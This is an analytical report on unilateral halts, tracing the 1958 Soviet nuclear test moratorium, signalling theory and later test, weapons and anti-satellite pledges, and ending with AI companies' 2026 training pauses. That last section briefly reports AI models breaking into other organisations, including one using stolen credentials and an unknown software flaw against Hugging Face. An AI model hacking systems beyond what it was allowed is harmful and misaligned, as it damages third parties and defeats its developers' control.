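During those years, both sides observed a halt on terms they had earlier rejected. Moscow had rejected a temporary suspension but then observed one. Washington had insisted for years that it would not stop testing without inspectors, and Eisenhower had made working inspection a condition of any extension beyond the first year, yet the United States continued its halt without them. By 1961 the delegates in Geneva had agreed on 17 clauses of a treaty but were still arguing about whether inspectors could make three visits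 a year or many more.

The Soviet Union also dropped its argument that it could keep testing until it matched the American and British total. It had carried out 21 tests since September, against more than 50 by the United States and Britain, so by its own rule it could have continued for months. In October it had said it would do so, and the Federation of American Scientists still gave this as the Soviet position in December. This threat was the only Soviet announcement about testing in 1958 that Moscow plainly did not carry out.

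### What happened to the credit of March

Sakharov feared that such a quick change of position would bring "a complete loss of trust" in the Soviet Union on testing, as he recalled in a passage quoted on sakharov.space. Reactions in October and November partly justified his fear. The State Department said the new tests confirmed its view of the halt as a "propaganda exercise". Allan Noble, a British minister, accused Moscow of presenting the United Nations with an ultimatum. After the November explosions, UN delegates condemned the Soviet Union for testing while it was negotiating a ban.

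The State Department and Noble had never given Moscow much credit, so they had little to withdraw. The *Times of India* matters more because India's government had wanted the tests to stop since 1954, but one newspaper did not speak for Nehru. On 5 October, in the first week of the Soviet series, India submitted its call for all the testing powers to halt immediately. The United States was exploding bombs in Nevada on nearly the same days, so a government angry about fallout that month had no reason to single out Moscow.

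The Soviet Union lost its best argument when it resumed testing on 30 September. Since March it had been able to say that it alone had stopped, and in the summer this was true. Now it was testing like the others, and for a few days in November it was the only one of the three still testing. Its diplomats could still say that it had stopped first and waited for months, but that was a much weaker claim to people worried about fallout.

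On 28 October Dulles suggested to reporters that Soviet scientists had discovered at the Conference of Experts how far behind they were in nuclear weapons, and that their government had therefore "lost interest in the suspension". The Soviet government called this absurd and answered that the experts had not discussed weapons. The denial is believable, since the conference was about detection. Dulles's theory also fits poorly with the fact that the Soviet Union stopped testing a few days later and did not resume for years.

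### From six months to nearly three years

The Soviet Union resumed testing too late to reverse the American move toward a halt, which its own March announcement had started. By the end of September Eisenhower had publicly named a date for stopping, and withdrawing then would have meant giving up a conference the United States had proposed. His scientists had advised him to stop after the Hardtack tests, and one more Soviet series did not overturn that advice.

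The autumn tests may even have helped the longer halt to last. By early November all three powers had just carried out many tests and had months of results to study, whereas in March only the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union had also tested a warhead for its long-range missile, and without that test Khrushchev might have found it harder to hold back his designers until 1961.

No Soviet record confirms this, and Sakharov expected the opposite. He told Kurchatov that new tests might delay a ban by several years and so cause hundreds of thousands or even millions of additional casualties from fallout. The three powers stopped testing within about five weeks of the first explosion he had tried to prevent, though they did not sign a test ban treaty until 1963.

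## When does a one-sided halt change what a rival does?

The United States followed the Soviet halt of March 1958 with its own that autumn, even though its State Department was still calling the Soviet halt a "propaganda exercise".

A one-sided halt can influence a rival in two ways. The rival may come to believe that the other side sincerely wants to stop, which makes it safer to stop as well. Or its view of the other side may not change, but it may find it politically harder to keep testing, because allies, voters and third countries can see that it is still testing and the other side is not. A rival may therefore stop testing without believing that the other side is sincere, or accept that the other side has honestly stopped and carry on testing to get ahead.

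### Costly signals

Any government can say that it wants to end testing, so saying it proves little. A costly signal is an act from which others can learn something about the actor, because an insincere actor would lose too much by performing it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that only the insincere actor's loss matters. A sincere government might lose almost nothing by stopping and still convince its rivals, provided they were sure that an insincere one would have kept testing.

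In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by bearing them at once, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty from audiences at home if they break their word. Leaders who keep their word never face that penalty, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about advanced AI.

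A government that cancels a test series it has already prepared gives up work it cannot recover. One that promises in front of its own parliament to stop testing makes it harder for itself to resume, at least if the parliament or the public can punish it for breaking the promise. The Supreme Soviet could hardly punish Khrushchev, and the exit clause let him resume without breaking his promise once the West had tested. He also gave up very little, since his designers lost perhaps a month or two of testing.

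There is some evidence that politicians respond to both kinds of signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that each kind affected how they judged a leader's resolve. But resolve means willingness to fight. Yoder argues that it is harder to persuade a rival that one's aims are harmless, for three reasons:

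- A country that is growing stronger has good reason to be agreeable for now, so its behaviour today reveals little about what it will do later.
- Stopping can be dangerous for a sincere government too, so some sincere governments will not risk it.
- The rival may not know which aim a concession serves.

The last problem was serious in 1958, when the CIA suspected that Moscow also wanted to make it harder for the West to use nuclear weapons at all. Even if Khrushchev had convinced Washington that he wanted to end testing, he would not have convinced it that his reasons were harmless.

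### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of a halt matters. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet leadership is sincere about ending tests. He expects a sincere leadership to announce a halt with 80% probability, and an insincere one that has finished a test series to announce one for the publicity with 60% probability.

Out of a hundred such leaderships, 30 would be sincere, and 24 of those would announce a halt. Of the 70 insincere ones, 42 would announce one too. The official would therefore see 66 halts, 24 of them from sincere leaderships, so an announcement should raise his estimate that the leadership means it only slightly, from 30% to about 36%.

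Now suppose that the halt comes in the middle of a series, when an insincere leadership would stop with probability only 0.1. Seven of the insincere leaderships halt, so 24 of the 31 halts are sincere, and his belief rises to about 77%. A sincere leadership is eight times as likely as an insincere one to stop in mid-series, but only a third more likely to stop after a finished series.

The example slightly overstates the effect of a mid-series halt, because a sincere leadership would also hesitate to abandon valuable tests. If the probability that it would stop mid-series is only 0.4, the official's belief in its sincerity rises to about 63%. The official's starting point matters even more. An official as distrustful as Donald Quarles may have begun nearer to 5%. With the original numbers, a halt after a finished series would have raised his belief to about 7%, and a mid-series halt to only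 about 30%.

### How much belief is enough?

The main result of Andrew Kydd's mathematical model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that distrustful states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains a version of this model with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

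| Outcome for a government | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It goes on while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both sides go on | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other goes on | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile governments lose equally if the other side takes advantage of them, but only a hostile government would rather take advantage than cooperate. In a single encounter, a benign government with these payoffs should hold back only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to be benign. In the worked example, a halt after a finished test series leaves its estimate below 50%, while a halt in the middle of a series raises it well above.

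In Kydd's model, two governments interact twice. If little is at stake the first time, a hostile government will hold back to win trust and exploit it later, so holding back does not show that a government is benign. If too much is at stake, even a benign government will not risk holding back. Between these extremes, only benign governments hold back, so two benign governments can recognise each other.

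Kydd argues that such a middle range exists however little the two sides trust each other, but the range can become narrow. With the payoffs above and trust at 30%, the first encounter must matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. With trust at 10%, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25, so two very suspicious governments would have to choose a first step of almost exactly the right size.

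Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment. Benign players identified each other best when the stakes were in the middle range, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much weaker than his model implies. Many benign pairs still competed, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Laboratory players are not governments, but the result is a reason to expect signals to work less well than the model predicts.

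### Osgood's scheme

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that a series of steps could change a rival's behaviour where a single gesture could not. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting at Harvard that the arms race offered some hope, because each power was used to answering the other's moves and might also answer a move towards restraint. He called his scheme GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

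One side would begin with a modest concession, announce it and invite an answer. If the other side responded, the next concession could be larger. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. This is close to Kydd's middle range. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book. They are useful for examining Khrushchev's halt, though he could not have read them in 1958.

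| Osgood's rule | The Soviet halt of March 1958 |
|---|---|
| Increase the risk only as the rival responds | One large step, with no smaller or larger ones announced to follow |
| Act in different fields and places | Moscow had also announced troop cuts in January |
| Do not let the rival predict the step | Washington had about a week's warning |
| Be sincere | Disputed |
| Announce it in public before carrying it out, and invite a response | Announced on the day it took effect, with an invitation |
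| Continue for a considerable time, whatever the rival does | Six months, including five while the West was testing |

The main weakness of Moscow's halt, which was strongest on publicity, was its lack of gradual steps. Eisenhower could accept or refuse a complete end to testing, but Moscow had not offered him a smaller first exchange, such as a ban on the largest explosions or a visit by foreign observers to a Soviet test site.

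The exit clause is harder to judge. Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, an early critique of such schemes, held that an initiative was genuine only if it came without a demand for reciprocity. The Soviet halt failed that standard from the day Moscow announced it. Osgood allowed an explicit invitation to reciprocate, but he wanted the initiative to continue even if nobody accepted. Khrushchev waited longer than his clause required before resuming tests, though not long enough to find out how Washington would behave once it had stopped testing.

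Horowitz also doubted that governments would respond as reasonably as Osgood hoped. He argued that officials under stress behave irrationally and that many people, such as workers in arms factories, depend on the arms race for their living. In 1958, the American weapons laboratories had a similar stake in the arms race.

### Pressure without belief

A halt can also change a rival's behaviour by raising the price of going on. A government deciding whether to continue testing can compare what it would gain from more tests with what they would cost it politically. It should continue if

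gain from continuing > political cost of continuing.

Suppose testing does a government 4 units of political harm while its rival is also testing, and 7 units once the rival stops. A government that expects to gain 9 units from its next tests will go ahead anyway. One that expects to gain 3 would have stopped even without the rival's halt. The halt changes the decision only for a government that expects to gain between 4 and 7.

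This audience pressure falls on a rival that has promised nothing, unlike the penalty in Fearon's account of tied hands, which falls on a leader who breaks a promise. The audience also doesn't have to trust the side that stopped. For example, a Japanese family worried about radioactive rain in the summer of 1958 needed to know only which countries were still exploding bombs.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described similar pressure in the other direction. He wrote that when Moscow answered Kennedy's conciliatory steps in 1963 with some of its own, Washington was "put on the spot" and had to respond or weaken the new mood. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes the passage to support a public campaign for such initiatives, but Etzioni also saw a danger that governments could lose control of the process.

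A halt may change what a rival stands to gain from further tests as well as what it stands to lose. A government that was testing mainly to keep up has less reason to go on once its rival stops, but one that wants a lead has more, because each new test puts it further ahead. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during a 19-month Soviet halt in the 1980s, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Audience pressure existed then too, but it was evidently not enough to stop the American tests.

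### Which of the two worked in 1958?

In August 1958 American officials were still arguing about inspection, and Eisenhower still insisted on it for any extension. If Moscow had persuaded them of its sincerity, they should have been less worried about cheating. The American embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviets wanted an agreement, but it probably based that view more on Soviet behaviour at the Geneva talks than on the March announcement.

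The American decision fits better with a weighing of what more tests would gain against the criticism they would draw. In April the Hardtack tests were ready and the United States had much to gain from them, so it went ahead despite the extra criticism. By late August Hardtack was almost over and Killian's scientists saw little or no gain in another series, while the technical talks had made a refusal to stop harder to defend. The Soviet halt could contribute to the American decision even though it supplied only part of this pressure.

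The comparison is loose because nobody in Washington quantified either side of it, and officials disagreed about both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hardly lowered their estimate of the gain, and Dulles gave much more weight to the political damage than they did. Part of the change between April and August was in whose estimate Eisenhower preferred.

Pressure can also keep a halt going, as it probably did when the United States chose not to resume testing after the Soviet explosions of November. The wording of the American offer did not require that restraint.

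### Can a cheap halt make things worse?

In the worked example, a halt that gives up little slightly raises the official's belief that the leadership is sincere, but such a halt can deepen mistrust if the rival expects a sincere government to do more. Suppose the official thinks that a sincere leadership would probably have invited inspectors, and would announce a halt without them with a probability of only 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an insincere one. His belief that the leadership is sincere then falls from 30% to about 18% after a halt without inspectors. Eisenhower's complaint about the exit clause rested on roughly this reasoning.

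Osgood, too, warned that allies and enemies would soon notice an insincere initiative, and that it would only intensify the cold war.

The damage from breaking a halt can last for decades. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many in the Reagan administration remembered the 1958 halt and the sudden Soviet return to testing three years later. Bidgood and Revill quote him as saying that they were determined "never to be taken in again". This is evidence against breaking a halt more than against starting one that requires little sacrifice, since they resented the resumption in 1961. They also overlooked that the United States had kept testing for seven months after Moscow first stopped.

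Patell and Guest also point out that most theories of signalling assume a government's character stays the same, but leaders change their minds or lose office. Khrushchev could have been sincere in March and still have decided by September that he needed more tests. In that case, an American official who believed him in the spring would have judged him correctly, but the judgement would have been out of date by September.

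### Conditions to check against other cases

Bidgood and Revill compared three one-sided steps: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Gorbachev's test halt of 1985 and the American nuclear cuts of 1991. They suggest that states should tell rivals privately before announcing a step publicly, so that it looks less like a stunt. This conflicts with Osgood's wish for surprise. The 1958 halt gives their advice some support, since Washington learned of it through intelligence and Dulles first thought of pre-empting it. They admit that three cases cannot prove a general rule. They also found that responses often came late or in an unexpected form, so a rival's failure to answer within weeks does not show that a halt had no effect.

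Their findings, McDonnell's study of nuclear cooperation and the events of 1958 together suggest eight conditions. Four make it more likely that a rival will believe a halt:

- **The halting side gives up work it was about to do.** In March 1958 Moscow gave up very little.
- **Others can check that it has stopped.** McDonnell finds that cooperation lasts better when cheating is hard to conceal. In 1958 outsiders could detect large explosions in the open air much more reliably than small ones underground.
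- **Going back would be difficult or embarrassing.** The exit clause made it fairly easy for Moscow.
- **The halt continues when the rival does not follow.** Moscow's did, for five months.

The other four make it more likely that the rival will match it, with or without belief:

- **The rival is near a stopping point of its own.** Bidgood and Revill advise acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. The United States was not at such a point in April 1958, but it was by the autumn.
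- **The rival does not expect to fall behind by stopping.** In 1958 Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about this.
- **The rival depends on people who want it to stop and can see that it has not.** Dulles feared losing the governments of Japan, West Germany and Britain.
- **The rival can move towards a halt without seeming to give in.** Eisenhower's offer of technical talks was a step of this kind, because he could present it as a test of Soviet sincerity.

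## Have other one-sided halts been matched?

Governments have matched some one-sided halts and refused to match others. The Soviet Union responded to President George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts of September 1991 with similar cuts eight days later. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half from August 1985 but could not persuade Ronald Reagan to join him. After Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly broke it.

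| Halt | What stopped | Had the halting side just finished? | Could others check? | Who was to follow | Who did, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Soviet Union | Nuclear tests | Yes, a large series | Only large explosions in the open air | United States and Britain | Both, after seven months |
| 1969, United States | Biological weapons | No, but the weapons had little military value | Hardly | All countries, by example | Soviet Union, on paper, after over two years |
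| 1985, Soviet Union | Nuclear tests | Disputed | Yes, better as time went on | United States | Nobody |
| 1991, United States | Deployment of most short-range nuclear weapons | No, but the weapons had lost their main purpose | Hardly | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, after eight days |
| 1991–92, Soviet Union, then France | Nuclear tests | Moscow had not tested for a year | Yes, except very small explosions | Other nuclear powers | France after six months, the United States after a year, then Britain |
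| 2022, United States | Missile tests that destroy satellites | It had destroyed none since 2008 | Yes, from the debris | All countries | Canada within weeks, then other allies, but not Russia or China |

### Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–87

Gorbachev's halt most closely resembles Khrushchev's, because the same country stopped the same activity and asked the same main rival to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports that an American lobby group had proposed a moratorium to Gorbachev's predecessor in January 1985. Gorbachev announced one on 29 July and began it on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

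Gorbachev first promised a five-month halt, then kept extending it. In March 1986 he said the Soviet Union would not test until the next American explosion. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 22 March, but the Soviet Union still did not resume testing, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. By December the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests during its halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986).

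Some American critics thought Gorbachev had given up as little by halting tests as Khrushchev had. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985) claimed that Moscow had already finished its tests for the year. The usual Soviet testing calendar weakens this criticism. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (Sands, Norris and Cochran, 1986) found that 65 percent of the tests at Semipalatinsk, the main site, took place in the second half of the year, so the halt began just as testing usually picked up. Even if Soviet designers had brought their 1985 tests forward, the halt still kept them from testing in the autumn of 1986.

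Gorbachev also went much further than Khrushchev on inspection. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that he would welcome American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time, which called the freeze "rather self-serving", reported that the administration suddenly began listening.

Gorbachev let some Americans in without waiting for Reagan's agreement. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed to put seismic stations around each country's main test site. Politburo members strongly opposed opening only the Soviet side. But by July American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Evgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who had arranged the work. The permanent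 stations were to use instruments in 300-foot boreholes. NRDC expected them to detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The West had no comparable monitoring in 1958.

### Why Washington refused

Reagan wanted to keep testing, so better inspection did not persuade him to match the Soviet halt. On the day Gorbachev announced it, the White House issued a statement, held by the Reagan Library (1985), inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The aim was to improve the monitoring of limits on testing, not to end testing. A week later, Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead in modernising its weapons. He would accept a permanent halt "when we've completed ours", according to The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985).

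Reagan took a firmer position in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985), a secret instruction of 23 December. It said that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests", an objection that no offer of inspectors could meet. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that American officials also wanted some tests for Reagan's space-based missile defence, known as "Star Wars".

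In a December statement, also at the Reagan Library (1985), the White House recalled that Moscow had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. That memory probably made it easier to refuse, but the directive would have led to a refusal anyway. Eisenhower's scientists had seen an advantage in stopping tests, whereas Reagan believed that the United States still had to catch up.

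He was also under less pressure from abroad. Since 1963 both countries had tested underground, so people in Japan no longer had to fear radioactive rain from each test series. Analysts at the FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev aimed his August extension mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

Some of those critics were in Congress, and they came fairly close to stopping most of the tests. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, provided the Soviet halt continued. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The vote shows that the halt, helped by the seismic stations, could influence American politicians, but those it influenced did not control enough of the government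 to impose their view.

### Why Gorbachev waited longer than Khrushchev

Gorbachev had stronger reasons than Khrushchev to wait, and his weapons designers probably had less reason to press him to resume testing. In 1958 Soviet designers were still proving the warheads for the country's first long-range missiles. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had conducted nearly 600 tests, so another year without them was a smaller loss, though still a loss. Gorbachev admitted in August 1986 that citizens were writing to him in "the tone of alarm" about the country's security.

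Gorbachev also stood to gain more from a matched halt than from a one-sided one. He argued that neither side could improve its weapons without tests, and a matched halt would have hampered Reagan's missile defence too. The House vote may have encouraged him, since he announced the last extension of his halt ten days later, but nothing in these papers confirms this.

By December 1986 his colleagues wanted to end the moratorium. Seven senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, made the case to the Central Committee in a secret paper, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They wrote that the moratorium had had "great importance in political terms" despite the American refusal, but that continuing it might harm Soviet security and would also do political damage.

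Soviet officials planned the return to testing to keep the goodwill their halt had earned. The Soviet Union would wait for the first American test of 1987, then test at about the same rate as before the halt. They chose a day for the announcement that suited Western weekend news. Khrushchev had resumed testing much more abruptly in 1958.

After the United States tested in early February 1987, Gorbachev declared that the moratorium no longer bound him. Before the Soviet tests resumed, officials told the American monitors to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The officials were much more willing to let foreigners confirm a halt than measure Soviet explosions.

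### The cuts and test halts of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspectors.

Both governments had lost their main use for these weapons. Many were meant for a war in central Europe, but Germany had since reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Communist hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American officials worried about who would control the smaller Soviet warheads if the country broke apart. Verification mattered less than usual because each side wanted to get rid of its own weapons whatever the other did.

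The exchange also had a longer history than eight days. Von Hippel and colleagues link it to Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, which helped produce a treaty on conventional forces two years later. These writers were friends and colleagues of Velikhov and may give Soviet initiatives a little too much credit. Still, the link is plausible, because the armies facing each other in Europe were the main reason for battlefield nuclear weapons.

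In the same reply Gorbachev declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He gave up little by doing so, because the last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October 1990 and the president of Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991 after a large protest movement. A UNESCO official quoted in Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the polygon* credits that movement with ending testing there.

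France followed on 8 April 1992 by suspending its tests for the rest of the year. Its prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, said that in 1993 "we will see whether the example is followed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The United States, which had tested two weeks earlier, at first planned to continue testing. In June a British minister told Parliament that his government's policy "remains unchanged", according to Hansard (1992).

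Congress then passed a moratorium on testing, as the House had tried to do in 1986. Bush reluctantly signed the nine-month halt in October. The law allowed up to 15 further tests for safety and reliability, and would end American testing by October 1996 if other countries had stopped. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Von Hippel, 2019) describes it as a response to the Soviet halt. That seems right but incomplete, because the Cold War had also ended and the United States no longer had the rival for which it had designed its weapons.

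President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium and never used the 15 tests. Britain stopped too, because it tested its warheads in Nevada. Workers there had prepared a British test, code-named Icecap, by the spring of 1993, but it never took place.

The other nuclear powers took longer to stop testing. France resumed in September 1995, carried out six tests and stopped for good in January 1996, when President Jacques Chirac said that the country's security "is assured", according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*. China tested until July 1996. Both stopped after completing the tests they wanted, much as the three powers had in 1958.

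### Biological weapons and satellites

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969 was more generous than Khrushchev's halt. It had no exit clause, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The programme was still active at the time, though Nixon's advisers saw little military value in such weapons for a country that had nuclear ones.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union later expanded its secret programme. Reagan accused Moscow of violating the convention in a 1985 report quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it before he emigrated, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed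 Nixon's announcement. Even a sincere halt that gives up something valuable can fail to convince a rival who cannot rule out hidden laboratories.

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the earth to hit their target. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in this way and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Such debris endangers every country's spacecraft and makes a broken promise easy to see. The pledge did not cover jamming, lasers or missile tests that destroyed nothing.

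Canada made the same pledge in May, and several other American allies had joined by the end of the year. That December the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained; they were the only countries besides the United States that had destroyed satellites with missiles. Most of the countries that followed the United States had no such tests to give up, so the large majority is better evidence of diplomatic support than of restraint by rivals.

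### Why famous cases are not a fair sample

Writers on graduated steps most often cite President John F. Kennedy's pledge of 10 June 1963. Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and eight weeks later the three powers signed a treaty banning tests there, in space and under water. But he announced in the same speech that the three powers had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Both sides had finished large atmospheric test series in 1962 and could continue testing underground, so the pledge probably sped up an agreement already within reach.

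A case like this becomes famous partly because a treaty followed, while other halts receive less attention. In War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov* (1986), Velikhov said that the Soviet Union had refrained from testing anti-satellite weapons for almost three years. In September 1985, the United States nevertheless destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from a fighter. The president refused to match the Soviet halt, but Congress then forced him to do so for a time by barring further tests against objects in space while that halt lasted.

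Unannounced halts are even easier to miss. The Soviet Union had already gone almost a year without a test when Gorbachev declared his moratorium in October 1991, but histories usually begin with the declaration. Governments also tend to announce a halt when stopping suits them or when they expect a good response, so announced halts look easier to make and more successful than halts in general.

The cases in the table are not independent either. Gorbachev's 1991 test halt was part of his answer to Bush's cuts, and Reagan's officials cited the experience of 1958–61 when they refused to stop testing in 1985. The share of the six halts that succeeded is therefore a poor estimate of the next one's chances. The cases are more useful for seeing why a particular rival followed or refused.

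### Nuclear test moratoria in late 2026

As of November 2026, the five largest nuclear powers still say they observe their moratoria on nuclear explosions. The last confirmed explosion was a North Korean test in September 2017, according to National Security Journal.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would make the halts binding, but it has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did, a condition close to the one Khrushchev attached to his halt in 1958.

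The American position has been unclear since October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered officials "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to a department that does not test nuclear weapons, and that it was uncertain whether he meant explosions at all. His energy secretary said the country was not planning any explosions "at this time", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

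Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The dispute is about very small or muffled explosions. In 2020 the State Department assessed that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", meaning they had released some energy from a nuclear reaction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that such experiments help Russia improve its weapons while the United States forgoes the benefit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* called an earlier version of the charge vague and noted that a senior American official had told Congress in 2015 that only North Korea had tested with a nuclear yield this century.

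Monitoring is far better than in 1958. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 percent of its planned network of 337 stations and laboratories was ready. Russia still operates all 32 of its own and sends the data to Vienna. But the organisation's inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

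A country might also try to hide a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. American scientists recently imitated this with conventional explosives in Nevada to help them detect the kind of secret test they suspect China of conducting, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The United States is also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to an October report, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

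The United States has a selfish reason to keep its halt. Experts told Losey (2025) in *Experts* that if it returned to full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. In November 2026 the Russian envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that Moscow would answer any foreign test with "proportionate" measures. Ulyanov thought it "too optimistic" to completely rule out a return to testing, according to Comănescu (2026) in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*.

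## How have the AI slowdowns announced in 2026 been received?

In the second half of 2026, two American companies interrupted some of their AI work, citing safety. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some training in August and again in September. Anthropic, which makes the rival system Claude, announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model. The heads of both companies also called on the industry to slow down. Several rivals praised the idea, but Google kept releasing new models. President Trump and Chinese state media rejected a slowdown, and critics suspected Anthropic of courting investors or trying to influence legislation in its own favour.

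The companies had several accidents to explain. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic, Meta and Google later admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its three cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

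### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay about the most capable AI models built so far. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could speed up progress further. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which worried him because a more capable system that behaved the same way could do far more damage. He thought such systems might, within six to twelve months, create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in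 losses. He believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law made this difficult.
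- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with China, while still restricting its access to advanced chips.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into his company too. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

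Altman had already been moving in this direction. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described his company's new position three days before Amodei's essay. At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman discussed whether rival companies might agree to a voluntary pause (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). AI company staff also called for a general slowdown in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

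Like Bulganin's conditional offers of the winter of 1957–58, these calls did not stop any work. An executive could support one and give up nothing until his rivals agreed. But a company could let in evaluators without waiting for its rivals or slowing down, which may be why OpenAI matched that promise so quickly.

### What OpenAI stopped in August and September

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a large AI model attempts tasks and its developers reward good results. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data.

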